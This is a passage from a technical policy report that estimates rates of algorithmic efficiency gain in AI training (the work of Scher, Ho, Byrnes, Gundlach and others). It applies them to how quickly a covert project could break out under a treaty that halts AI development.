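Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of the MIRI agreement, also did not use *k*. Scher's December 2025 post for MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. Scher then fitted a line to these models' training compute over time, on a logarithmic scale, to get the rate of efficiency gain for that threshold.

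Seven of the twelve thresholds gave rates between 9× and 26× a year. The median was 16×, a halving time of three months. Scher also averaged the logarithmic slopes, weighting each threshold by how much he trusted it, and got 57× (rounded to 60× in the title), a halving time of two months.

The higher figure, an average of 57× a year, depends heavily on one threshold. Models that reached a score of 45 gave a rate of almost 30,000× a year, based on six record-setters in less than seven months. Without that threshold, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, the average falls to 25×. The median barely changes, so it is the better summary of these data. Scher's overall estimate, which also takes earlier work into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2× and 200×.

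As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and scored higher. That is an elevenfold saving, equivalent to 47× a year. But the newer model, a reasoning model, wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index's tests, so some of the computation had moved from training to use. Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous capabilities, because running a model for one task costs little compared with the budgets of many bad actors.

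### The dispute over Scher's method

One critic argued in the comments that the result came from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both used a lot of compute for their capabilities, so any line that starts from them falls steeply. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×. The critic accepted that their original claim was wrong, but still thought the drop in the average was large for removing two models.

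Their other objection is stronger. Individual thresholds gave rates from 1.2× to more than 10^16× a year, depending on which compute estimates Scher included, and a reliable method should not be so sensitive to that choice. Scher replied that he did not claim a precise figure, and that even the lower results were mostly above the 3× he had previously believed. A third participant pointed out that the index's scores for many older models were estimates of unclear origin. Using only data from July 2024 onwards, Scher got a median of 17×.

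The method is also biased, as its author acknowledges. Most compute figures are estimates, and the method picks the lowest one at each capability level, so a model with an underestimated figure is likely to end up on the line. An early version of the analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few wrong entries for small models. The data also omit many proprietary models because their compute figures are unavailable. OpenAI's o1, for example, might have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, which would have made that line less steep.

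The most absurd results come from models released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that were a monthly rate of progress, efficiency would improve by 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. The difference arose because two companies used different amounts of compute on similar models, not because efficiency improved that quickly. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week apart, create the same problem at Scher's threshold of 45.

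Differences between companies distort the measured rate of efficiency gain less over longer periods. A tenfold difference in efficiency between the companies that made the first and last models multiplies the apparent yearly rate by 10 if the models are one year apart, but by only 2.2 if they are three years apart. An analyst should check the dates of the first and last models on a trend line before using its slope.

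### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and the critic each forecast the least training compute any model would need to score 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came out on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
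| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20× (2× to 200×) |
| The critic | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13× (4× to 63×) |

The date has passed, but the current index cannot be used to settle the question. Artificial Analysis has changed the index version since then, so a score of 65 no longer represents the same ability. A fair check would require running the ten old benchmarks on efficient models released before the deadline, with a trustworthy compute figure for each model.

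Even a clean result might not have separated the two views, because their central forecasts correspond to similar halving times, 2.8 and 3.3 months. If efficiency had improved 3× a year, the answer would have been about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is outside the critic's interval but inside Scher's wider one. The critic also said that this target would tend to overstate the kind of progress they had in mind, partly because developers increasingly train for benchmarks.

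### What the estimates imply for breakout time

The last column of this table applies each central rate to the earlier example of 1,000 hidden H100s and a target that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP at signing. It leaves out *P*, the time for work other than training.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Interval | Halving time | Earliest finish after signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7× | 1.5× to 64× (recalculated) | 8.4 months | 4.5 years |
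| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2× to 40× | 6.6 months | 3.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× | 4.6 months | 2.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | 10× | 2× to 400× | 3.6 months | 2.3 years |
| MIRI (Scher), median | 16× | – | 3.0 months | 2.0 years |
| MIRI (Scher), weighted average | 57× | – | 2.0 months | 1.4 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 3.6 months | 2.3 years |

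The central rates differ by a factor of about 20, but the finishing dates differ by a factor of only three. The dates vary more within Ho's 80% interval alone, where the earliest finish ranges from 5.9 years at 2× to 1.5 years at 50×. *The Closing Window* gives the range in the literature as 3× to 60×, which covers the central estimates but not their intervals.

Ho's best guess of 10× a year is a judgement rather than the output of a model, and Ho says it might change from day to day. It is higher than most of the statistical estimates because it is meant to include post-training. Ho also questions the guess, because at 10× a year efficiency would have improved nearly a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs and came out almost six years apart. Better training data and gains that grow with the size of the training run may account for much of this improvement,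 though Ho is not sure that they are enough to explain it.

### Errors that the estimates share

The 2024 study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can bias the estimate. If the developers with the best methods also run the largest training runs, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to compute. Because compute has grown every year, the fit then attributes too much of the improvement over time to compute, and the estimated efficiency gain is too low. If the developers with the best methods instead use less compute than their rivals, the estimate is too high.

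Ho calls the objection potentially devastating and accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. If that refers to the exponential rate, a halving time of 8.4 months would become more than six years. But nobody has shown whether the published rate is too high or too low. Rich companies can hire the best researchers as well as buy the most chips, which would make the published rate too low. DeepSeek is an example of the opposite pattern. The objection is a good reason to widen the interval in both directions, but not to move its centre.

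Training models for particular benchmarks can also inflate the estimates, because scores then rise faster than general ability. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on nine recent benchmarks that leading companies report with results on ten that they do not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real and built up over three years, removing it would lower their main estimate from 6× to about 4.6×. The comparison would not detect training that raises scores on both groups equally.

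Missing data on post-training compute is harder to correct for. Developers publish little about it, so most datasets count only pre-training compute. If post-training takes up a growing share of the total, these datasets increasingly understate the compute used for new models, and the estimated rate of efficiency gain is too high. Scher believes that the share is below 10% for the great majority of the models in his data, with Grok 4 as an exception. An error of that size hardly affects the rate, but the error would grow if more developers used as large a share of their compute for post-training as Grok 4's developer did.

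There is little evidence on efficiency gains from post-training. Ho's essay cites an estimate that early reasoning models needed about ten times less training compute for the same results on some science and mathematics tests, but that was one large step and is weak evidence of a yearly rate. Anthropic has published an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training. Multiplying this by 3× for pre-training gives 9× a year, close to Ho's best guess, but Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure.

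### Whether the pace has changed

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Ho and colleagues found a possible break in April 2024, when the yearly rise in frontier capability went from 0.35 units to 0.69. Epoch AI later reported a similar contrast on its own capability index, which has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

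These figures combine the effects of compute and methods, but a rough calculation can separate them. Tadepalli cites 4.5× annual growth in frontier training compute. With a *k* of 0.168, that growth accounts for 0.25 units of capability a year. Better methods would then have added 0.10 units a year before the break and 0.44 after it, which correspond to efficiency gains of 1.8× and 13× a year.

If this is right, the 2024 study and Scher's post could both be roughly correct about their own periods, and an analyst should prefer the recent rate. The calculation assumes that compute grew steadily and that *k* stayed the same, and neither is certain. The break itself is also doubtful, because the detection method found one 38% of the time in simulated data with no acceleration.

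*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence for a slower pace. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that models usually reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They then fitted this upper boundary to older models and tested it on newer ones. The boundary still held on four of six tasks, with an error below 2% in the share of newer models that fell under it. It kept advancing only in mathematical reasoning.

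That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain every year across all abilities. But it does not rule out fast progress by the best developers, because a few exceptionally efficient models barely affect a boundary fitted to thousands, whereas Scher's lines consist entirely of such models. The gap between mathematics and the other tasks also suggests that a single rate hides large differences between capabilities. An analyst working on a treaty would want the rate for the capability it prohibits.

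### Falling prices as a cross-check

The price of using AI gives evidence of efficiency gains that does not depend on estimates of training compute. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. Better methods caused only part of this, since cheaper chips and competition between companies also lowered prices. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open models, which any company can host. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, about 1.3× a year, which left a gain of around 3× a year. For a test of graduate-level science, the gain was 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5× to 6.8×.

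Epoch AI's more recent figures are much higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the price of a given score has fallen 13× a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on the same science test cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. The full study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), tracks prices since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Prices fell fastest in mathematics, at 16× to 19× a year, and slowest in games, at 7× to 10×.

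The 13× includes the effects of hardware and competition. Dividing by 1.3 for hardware leaves 10×, which still includes the effect of competition. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall at a rate of 75× a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. If so, the later rate better reflects improvements in methods. Dividing that rate by 1.3 for hardware gives 3.6× a year, close to the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

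The price evidence therefore favours a rate nearer 3× than 10×, but it concerns the cost of running models, which can change independently of the cost of training them. A developer can lower running costs by training a small model for much longer than usual. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold reduction achieved this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute.

For the same reason, the agreement between several well-known figures means little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critical post from February 2026, lists three that correspond to halving times of 6 to 8 months: Epoch AI's older estimate, the 4× a year given by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the 3× from *The Price of Progress*. Epoch AI's estimate concerns pre-training up to 2023, the 3× concerns running costs, and Amodei's figure is a guess by someone with access to private data.

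Few new measurements have appeared since Ho's essay. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, had no newer estimate of the yearly training rate. That month the group moved its capability index to a Bayesian statistical model, which it says in *Our latest work* gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Refitting with that model could change the 6× estimate from Ho and colleagues, or at least its interval.

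The most recent overall figure, published by Tadepalli in October 2026, is 2.5× a year (0.92 on a natural-log scale), with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli averaged four older estimates rather than collecting new data. The price-based estimate of 3.2× gets half the weight. The other half is split evenly between the 2024 language-model study, a 2022 study of image recognition that found a halving time of 9 months, and an estimate of 1.1× a year for gains that do not depend on the scale of training. Without that last estimate, the average would be 3×.

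Tadepalli gave running costs the most weight, which made sense for estimating how much work automated researchers could do on a fixed stock of chips. But a covert project first has to train its model, so the 2.5× figure is no reason to lower an estimate based on recent training runs, even though it is the newest number available.

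## Choosing the rate that fits a covert project

The estimates range from 3× to 60× a year partly because they measure different things. A government that wants to rebuild a model it could use last year benefits from different improvements than one that wants the most capable model in the world. Either government would also have to work in secret, without some of the help that ordinary companies had when researchers measured their progress.

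### Rebuilding a known capability or reaching a new one

Catch-up progress, which Scher measured for MIRI, is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Anyone with release dates, test scores and compute figures can estimate it. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities that no model has yet. Measuring it requires knowing what the old methods would have achieved with today's compute, but no company will pay for a giant training run with an outdated design. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate, or estimate the value of extra compute from families of models, as Ho and colleagues did with Llama.

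Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an "access effect", the fall in the spending needed to reach a given performance, from a "performance effect", the rise in the performance that a given budget buys. Catch-up progress is essentially the access effect, and frontier progress is the performance effect for whoever has the largest budget. Pilz and colleagues measure compute in dollars, so cheaper chips add to both effects. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips benefits only from the part of each effect that comes from better methods.

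In their example, a large developer reaches a dangerous capability first, a mid-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large developer has a stronger model, which it can use to build defences. A halt removes this protection because the large developers stop improving their models. If a violator then surpasses the best existing model, nobody has a stronger one to build defences with.

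Passing the frontier is much harder than catching up to it, at least judging by models that don't reason at length before answering. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 such models from late 2022 to early 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, whose training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. But the least compute that any major developer needed to reach a fixed and rather low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Over the 26 months from January 2023, these falls averaged about 6× and 63× a year.

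Efficiency gains shared by the whole field totaled only 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or 3× to 4× a year. These gains were not steady, since the regression shows no further shared gain between the second and third of its three periods. Much of the remaining improvement came from differences between developers and between models from the same developer, so a covert team would not automatically match the most efficient of them.

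The finding about the best models is probably somewhat out of date. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use when answering, and they relied on outside estimates for the largest proprietary models. OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI did this by putting more effort into post-training a smaller model. So better methods can sometimes advance the frontier without a larger training run.

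Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of their models. Copying can be quick. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure model, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Under a halt, a covert project could copy methods and train on existing models' outputs until it matched the best of them, but it would have to do original research to go further.

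An analyst estimating breakout time to a new capability therefore has to raise the compute requirement *C* above that of the largest existing run, by an unknown factor, and switch to a halving time based on frontier progress.

### Byrnes's case against a steady rate

The measured rates combine several kinds of improvement. Steven Byrnes separates them in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and concludes that better learning algorithms account for little of the total. Excluding the transformer, Byrnes estimates that architectures, optimisers (the rules that adjust a model's parameters) and similar changes improved efficiency by less than 10× between 2018 and early 2026. That is about 30% a year, which halves the compute needed every 32 months. If a covert project had only this kind of progress, 1,000 hidden H100s would need 12 years to reach the 5 × 10^26 FLOP target, instead of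 4.1 years at 3× a year.

Byrnes puts other improvements in separate categories. Some let models handle longer inputs. Others tune software to particular chips, which can't continue indefinitely because no chip can exceed 100% utilisation. Better data can add a lot, and techniques such as reasoning training create abilities that Byrnes would rather not express as efficiency. Byrnes attributes most of Epoch AI's old eight-month halving time to a few early changes that save more compute in larger runs.

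Byrnes also doubts Dario Amodei's figure of 4× a year. Over seven years it would compound to 16,000×, and Byrnes suspects that it partly double-counts gains. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain, although an outsider would see only more chips running at the usual utilisation. One commenter replied that Amodei was describing the current pace, not the average since 2018. Byrnes accepted the correction but doubted that progress had been much slower in 2020.

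The same double counting can occur in a breakout calculation, where utilisation belongs in the cluster's speed *R* and efficiency gains belong in *C*. Another commenter collected published utilisation figures, which rose from 30% on a single chip in 2019 to between 38% and 55% in large runs from 2022 to 2025. A covert project has little to gain from higher utilisation, because the 50% assumed for the hidden clusters is already near the top of that range.

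As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, roughly 600× less than the $43,000 or so it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, learning algorithms 5×, software tuning 2.5× and better data 8×. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100×, or 1.9× a year. This rate depends on the guessed split, and a small model from 2019 may not be representative of large ones.

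Several replies weaken the low estimate for learning algorithms. That estimate relies heavily on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that tested only a handful of changes, none from after mid-2023. A commenter listed many more from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models, including an optimiser called Muon that may give a 2× efficiency gain by itself. One of the experimenters confirmed that these later methods were outside the study's scope. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, first estimated a 3–5× gain beyond the transformer, then raised this to 10× after such comments.

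Another commenter argued that reasoning training should count as efficiency, since a small model that has it can match a larger one that doesn't. This definition is more useful for breakout time, because inspectors care how much compute the prohibited capability takes, whatever the reason for the saving. Byrnes's categories still help identify which savings a covert project would have. The project would start with every architecture and optimiser published by the day of signing, so those gains belong in *C*, and only later discoveries shorten the wait.

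### Data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls Millidge's argument the best case for that view. Developers used to train on mostly unfiltered web pages, but they now filter their text heavily and add synthetic data, which other models generate for the tasks they want a model to do well. They also pay experts to write examples, and one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than a billion dollars. Ho adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than gains that depend on larger runs.

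Companies' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves. Controlled comparisons are more informative. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which Nvidia trained models of the same size on a trillion tokens (fragments of words) from different public web collections. The models' average scores over ten tests ranged from 53.2 to 60.1, a difference larger than the benefit of the architectural change that the paper proposes.

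Estimates that use loss may miss much of the gain from better training data. Byrnes notes that better data only slightly improves a model's predictions on a fixed body of text but can raise its benchmark scores a lot. In a report on one of its models, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex found only 42% agreement between ranking its test runs by loss on held-out training documents and ranking them by benchmark scores. The 2024 language-model study, which used loss, may therefore suit a project that cannot improve its data, while benchmark studies describe developers who can.

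A covert project could start with existing public datasets. Improving on them takes documents, people and chips. Yandex, for example, drew on its own search index and trained a model to pick out useful pages. Running that model over the whole collection would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so Yandex first applied filters that needed less compute, which cut the total by more than a factor of ten. Even 20,000 GPU-hours would occupy 16 chips for seven weeks. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, it took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*.

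Small projects also have trouble testing their data. Several of Yandex's methods for rewriting documents helped in small experiments, but the benefit faded when Yandex combined them or used them in longer runs. A team that can run only small tests will sometimes choose methods that help less in the full run. This is a reason to assume that a covert project gets less than the full measured gain from data, though nobody has measured how much less.

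### Distillation and the models that remain in use

Distillation gives the clearest advantage to a party that is catching up. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) trained a small "student" model to imitate BERT, a language model. The student was 40% smaller and 60% faster, and kept 97% of BERT's language understanding. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

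That 33-fold saving is probably too high for a modern general-purpose model. The evidence in Epoch AI's essay on catching up is patchy, but it weakly favours a several-fold saving, probably less than tenfold, if the student must keep a broad range of abilities. Savings on a single skill can be much larger. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models, the saving in pre-training compute was several-fold on a graduate-level science test and several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Shrinking the student further lowers its scores. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

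The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) agrees with draft guidelines from the European Commission that developers should count it. That makes sense for a regulator, since a company could otherwise train a huge teacher and report only the student's compute. Counting it in a breakout estimate would be a mistake, because a covert project does not have to spend compute on a teacher that already exists.

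How much this helps depends on what the agreement leaves available:

- **The parameters are public.** If a downloadable model already has the capability, a violator needs no training run at all, only chips to run the model and perhaps some fine-tuning. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models small enough for consumer hardware reach frontier performance within a year.
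- **People can use the model but not download it.** The project can collect its answers. R1's students learned from about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one pass over them with 32 billion parameters takes 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. With 16-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, sixteen H100s could do that in about 27 hours, and the run is far below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The student had already been through its own pre-training, however, so the project would also need a suitable base model.
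- **The owner withholds the model.** The project can't distil from it without stealing the parameters, a risk that Pilz and colleagues mention.

Imitating a teacher does not by itself produce a model that surpasses it. All of R1's students scored below R1. To surpass the teacher, a project needs something the teacher can't supply, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes one possible route, in which developers repeatedly use extra computation to get better answers from a model and then train a successor on them. This could in principle produce a model better than the original teacher, but the project would need chips to generate the answers as well as to train on them.

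Distillation also complicates the use of a catch-up rate after signing. A commenter argued to Byrnes that inventing the technique produced a one-time gain. Byrnes replied that costs keep falling because each new generation of teacher models makes students of a given size better. The commenter's description fits an effective halt better, because the teachers would stop improving, whereas they improved constantly during the years that the 2023 to 2025 catch-up rates cover.

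It may therefore be more accurate to divide *C* once by the saving from distillation and then use a slower rate of progress. For the 1,000 hidden H100s, a one-time saving of 5× followed by progress of 3× a year gives an earliest finish after 2.7 years. Scher's median catch-up rate of 16× a year, without the one-time saving, gives 2.0 years. Combining the 16× rate with the one-time saving would count distillation twice.

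### Post-training and the chips needed to run a model

A project that already has a capable model can often improve it with little additional training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after pre-training and estimated how much more training compute would give the same improvement. Most techniques were worth more than a 5× increase, and many more than 20×. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, though some techniques made the model need much more compute to run.

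| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use tools such as a calculator | over 20× on some tests | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Learning from a teacher's detailed explanations | about 10× | 2.5% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9× on many tests | none | 10× |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26× on one mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |

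These gains apply to particular benchmarks, and multiplying them together would exaggerate the total. Davidson and colleagues compared published results instead of running their own experiments, so they have little confidence in any single figure. The compute requirements are more certain, and they matter for the caps. DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so fine-tuning a model like it with 0.1% of that compute would take 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At the same speed, sixteen H100s could finish the fine-tuning in a little over four days, within the range that the MIRI draft leaves free.

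Reasoning training is a broader improvement. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its probable reasoning successor. They fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their pre-training compute and read off the compute that matched o1's score. The gain was about 9× on the graduate-level science test. Across three science and mathematics tests and several pairs of models, it was around 10×, ranging from 1× to 100×. In a wider set of benchmarks, about a tenth showed essentially no benefit from reasoning.

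A comparison of two Claude models suggested that extra training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. If so, each accounts for a factor of about 3. The gain from longer thinking requires extra compute every time the model runs. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 10 to 20 times as much text, so a cluster that could run 1,000 copies of a model giving short answers could run only 50 to 100 copies thinking at this length.

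A smaller model that uses more compute per answer can stay under a training cap that would have stopped a larger one. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that heavier use of compute after training could undermine training-compute thresholds. A chip cap limits this substitution to a degree that depends on the violator's goal. A few chips may be enough if the violator needs one answer, such as a method for attacking a particular computer system, and can wait for it. Replacing a large research staff would take many copies of the model running at once, so a breakout estimate for that capability should include the chips needed to run the model as well as those needed to train it.

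The tenfold gain from reasoning is also easy to count twice. An analyst should divide *C* by ten only if it comes from an older model without reasoning training, because otherwise *C* already reflects the gain.

The table below uses the rates from the earlier studies. For frontier progress, it uses a rough central value of 3× a year, between Byrnes's 1.3× for learning algorithms alone and the 6× from Ho and colleagues' main method.

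| Violator's aim and resources | Rate to use | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Use a capability that a downloadable model has | None; count the time to get chips and adapt the model | A training estimate makes breakout time too long |
| Rebuild a known capability with a teacher available | Catch-up, 10× to 20× a year; or a one-time cut in *C*, then about 3× | The fast rate makes breakout time too short once teachers stop improving; either may make it too long for one narrow skill |
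| Rebuild a known capability without a teacher | 3× to 6× a year | Breakout time too short if the project cannot get better data |
| Pass the best existing model | Frontier, about 3× a year, with *C* above the largest existing run | Too long if the project finds another advance as large as reasoning; too short if it discovers little by itself |
| Pass under a training cap with many chips to run the model | The rate for its aim, and a one-time cut of about 10× if *C* predates reasoning models | Too short for tasks where longer thinking helps little |

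## Adjusting for the size of the covert training run

Some methods reduce training compute by the same factor at every scale, but others reduce it by a far larger factor in large runs than in small ones. The calculations so far have assumed the first kind, so a method that saves 3× on a run of 10^20 FLOP also saves 3× on a run of 10^26. Most published rates of efficiency gain come from years when the largest runs were growing more than fourfold a year. A covert project under a cap has a roughly fixed amount of compute, so its efficiency may improve more slowly than those rates.

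### The gain as a function of compute

Let *C* be the compute an old method needs to reach some level of performance. The new method reaches the same level with *C* / *f*(*C*), where *f*(*C*) is the compute-equivalent gain. If the gain depends on scale, *f* changes with *C*.

Loss curves show how this can happen. A model's loss usually falls as a power of training compute, towards a floor *E* that no amount of compute can get below. Suppose the two methods follow

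old: *L* = *E* + *A*₁ *C*^(−*a*)

new: *L* = *E* + *A*₂ *C*^(−*b*).

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

*f*(*C*) = (*A*₁/*A*₂)^(1/*b*) × *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*).

If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger than *a*, the new curve is steeper and the gain grows with compute as long as both power laws hold.

As a numerical example, we can use two curves from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The old method is the LSTM, the type of network most language models used before the transformer, with *a* = 0.067 and *A*₁ = 39.7. The new method is a modern transformer, with *b* = 0.093 and *A*₂ = 86.2. With these values, the formula becomes *f*(*C*) = 0.00024 × *C*^0.2796.

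| Compute with an LSTM (FLOP) | Compute with a transformer (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7× |
| 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26× |
| 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94× |
| 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^19 | 340× |

The gain rises 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in *C*. Although the exponents differ by only 0.026, the gain from the same invention is almost 50 times as large in the last row of the table as in the first. The last three rows extrapolate beyond the range of the LSTM experiments.

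### Experiments on small models

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 language-model study implies for the years from 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, replacing one component of a model with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Their baseline was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Changing where the network normalises its internal values gave the largest single gain, 1.87×. A better optimiser gave 1.67×, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44×, and a newer activation function 1.17×. Different learning-rate schedules made almost no difference.

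Multiplying these separate gains, including the gain from switching from an LSTM to a transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7×, but the complete modern transformer was only 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM. An analyst who multiplies gains from separate papers is likely to overestimate the total in the same way.

Since these components explained so little of the 22,000×, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each type. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 units of the loss floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 units. (The formula above gives slightly lower values because the published exponents are rounded.) Replacing four modern components of the transformer with their 2017 versions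 hardly changed the exponent, and neither did changing the optimiser, so the gains from these components and the optimiser seem to be about the same at every scale tested.

The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identified is a better balance between data and parameters. An influential OpenAI recipe from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, put most of any extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that developers should increase model size and training text about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change instead of measuring it. Their formula gives about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their trend estimate for notable models in 2023. The very largest runs that year used more compute. They acknowledge that many developers never disclosed which recipe they followed.

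At that 2023 level of compute, the reconstructed total looks like this:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352× |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× |
| All the scale-invariant changes together | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

In logarithmic terms, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues' 2026 abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives a total of 6,930×, but the latest version of the paper gives the lower figure. That version leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which might come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small, untested improvements.

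An efficiency gain of 3,360× over eleven years averages 2.1× a year. For models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20×, or 1.3× a year, which is slower than the improvement in chips over the same period.

### Progress over time or growth in compute

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, which is about how fast the budgets of notable models grew. The transformer uses a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, and nothing but the compute ever changes. The efficiency of these models would improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but would stay at 2× when measured against an ordinary transformer.

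Gundlach and colleagues use this example to show that the measured rate depends on the reference algorithm. Some of the progress that earlier studies attribute to the passage of time may have come from running a 2017 invention at larger and larger scales.

A breakout estimate must measure efficiency gains against the best methods on the day of signing, because *C* is the compute required with those methods. *C* therefore already reflects the transformer's whole advantage over the LSTM. Only new methods can lower the requirement further, so an analyst who applies the full historical rate of efficiency gains after signing double-counts part of the transformer's gain.

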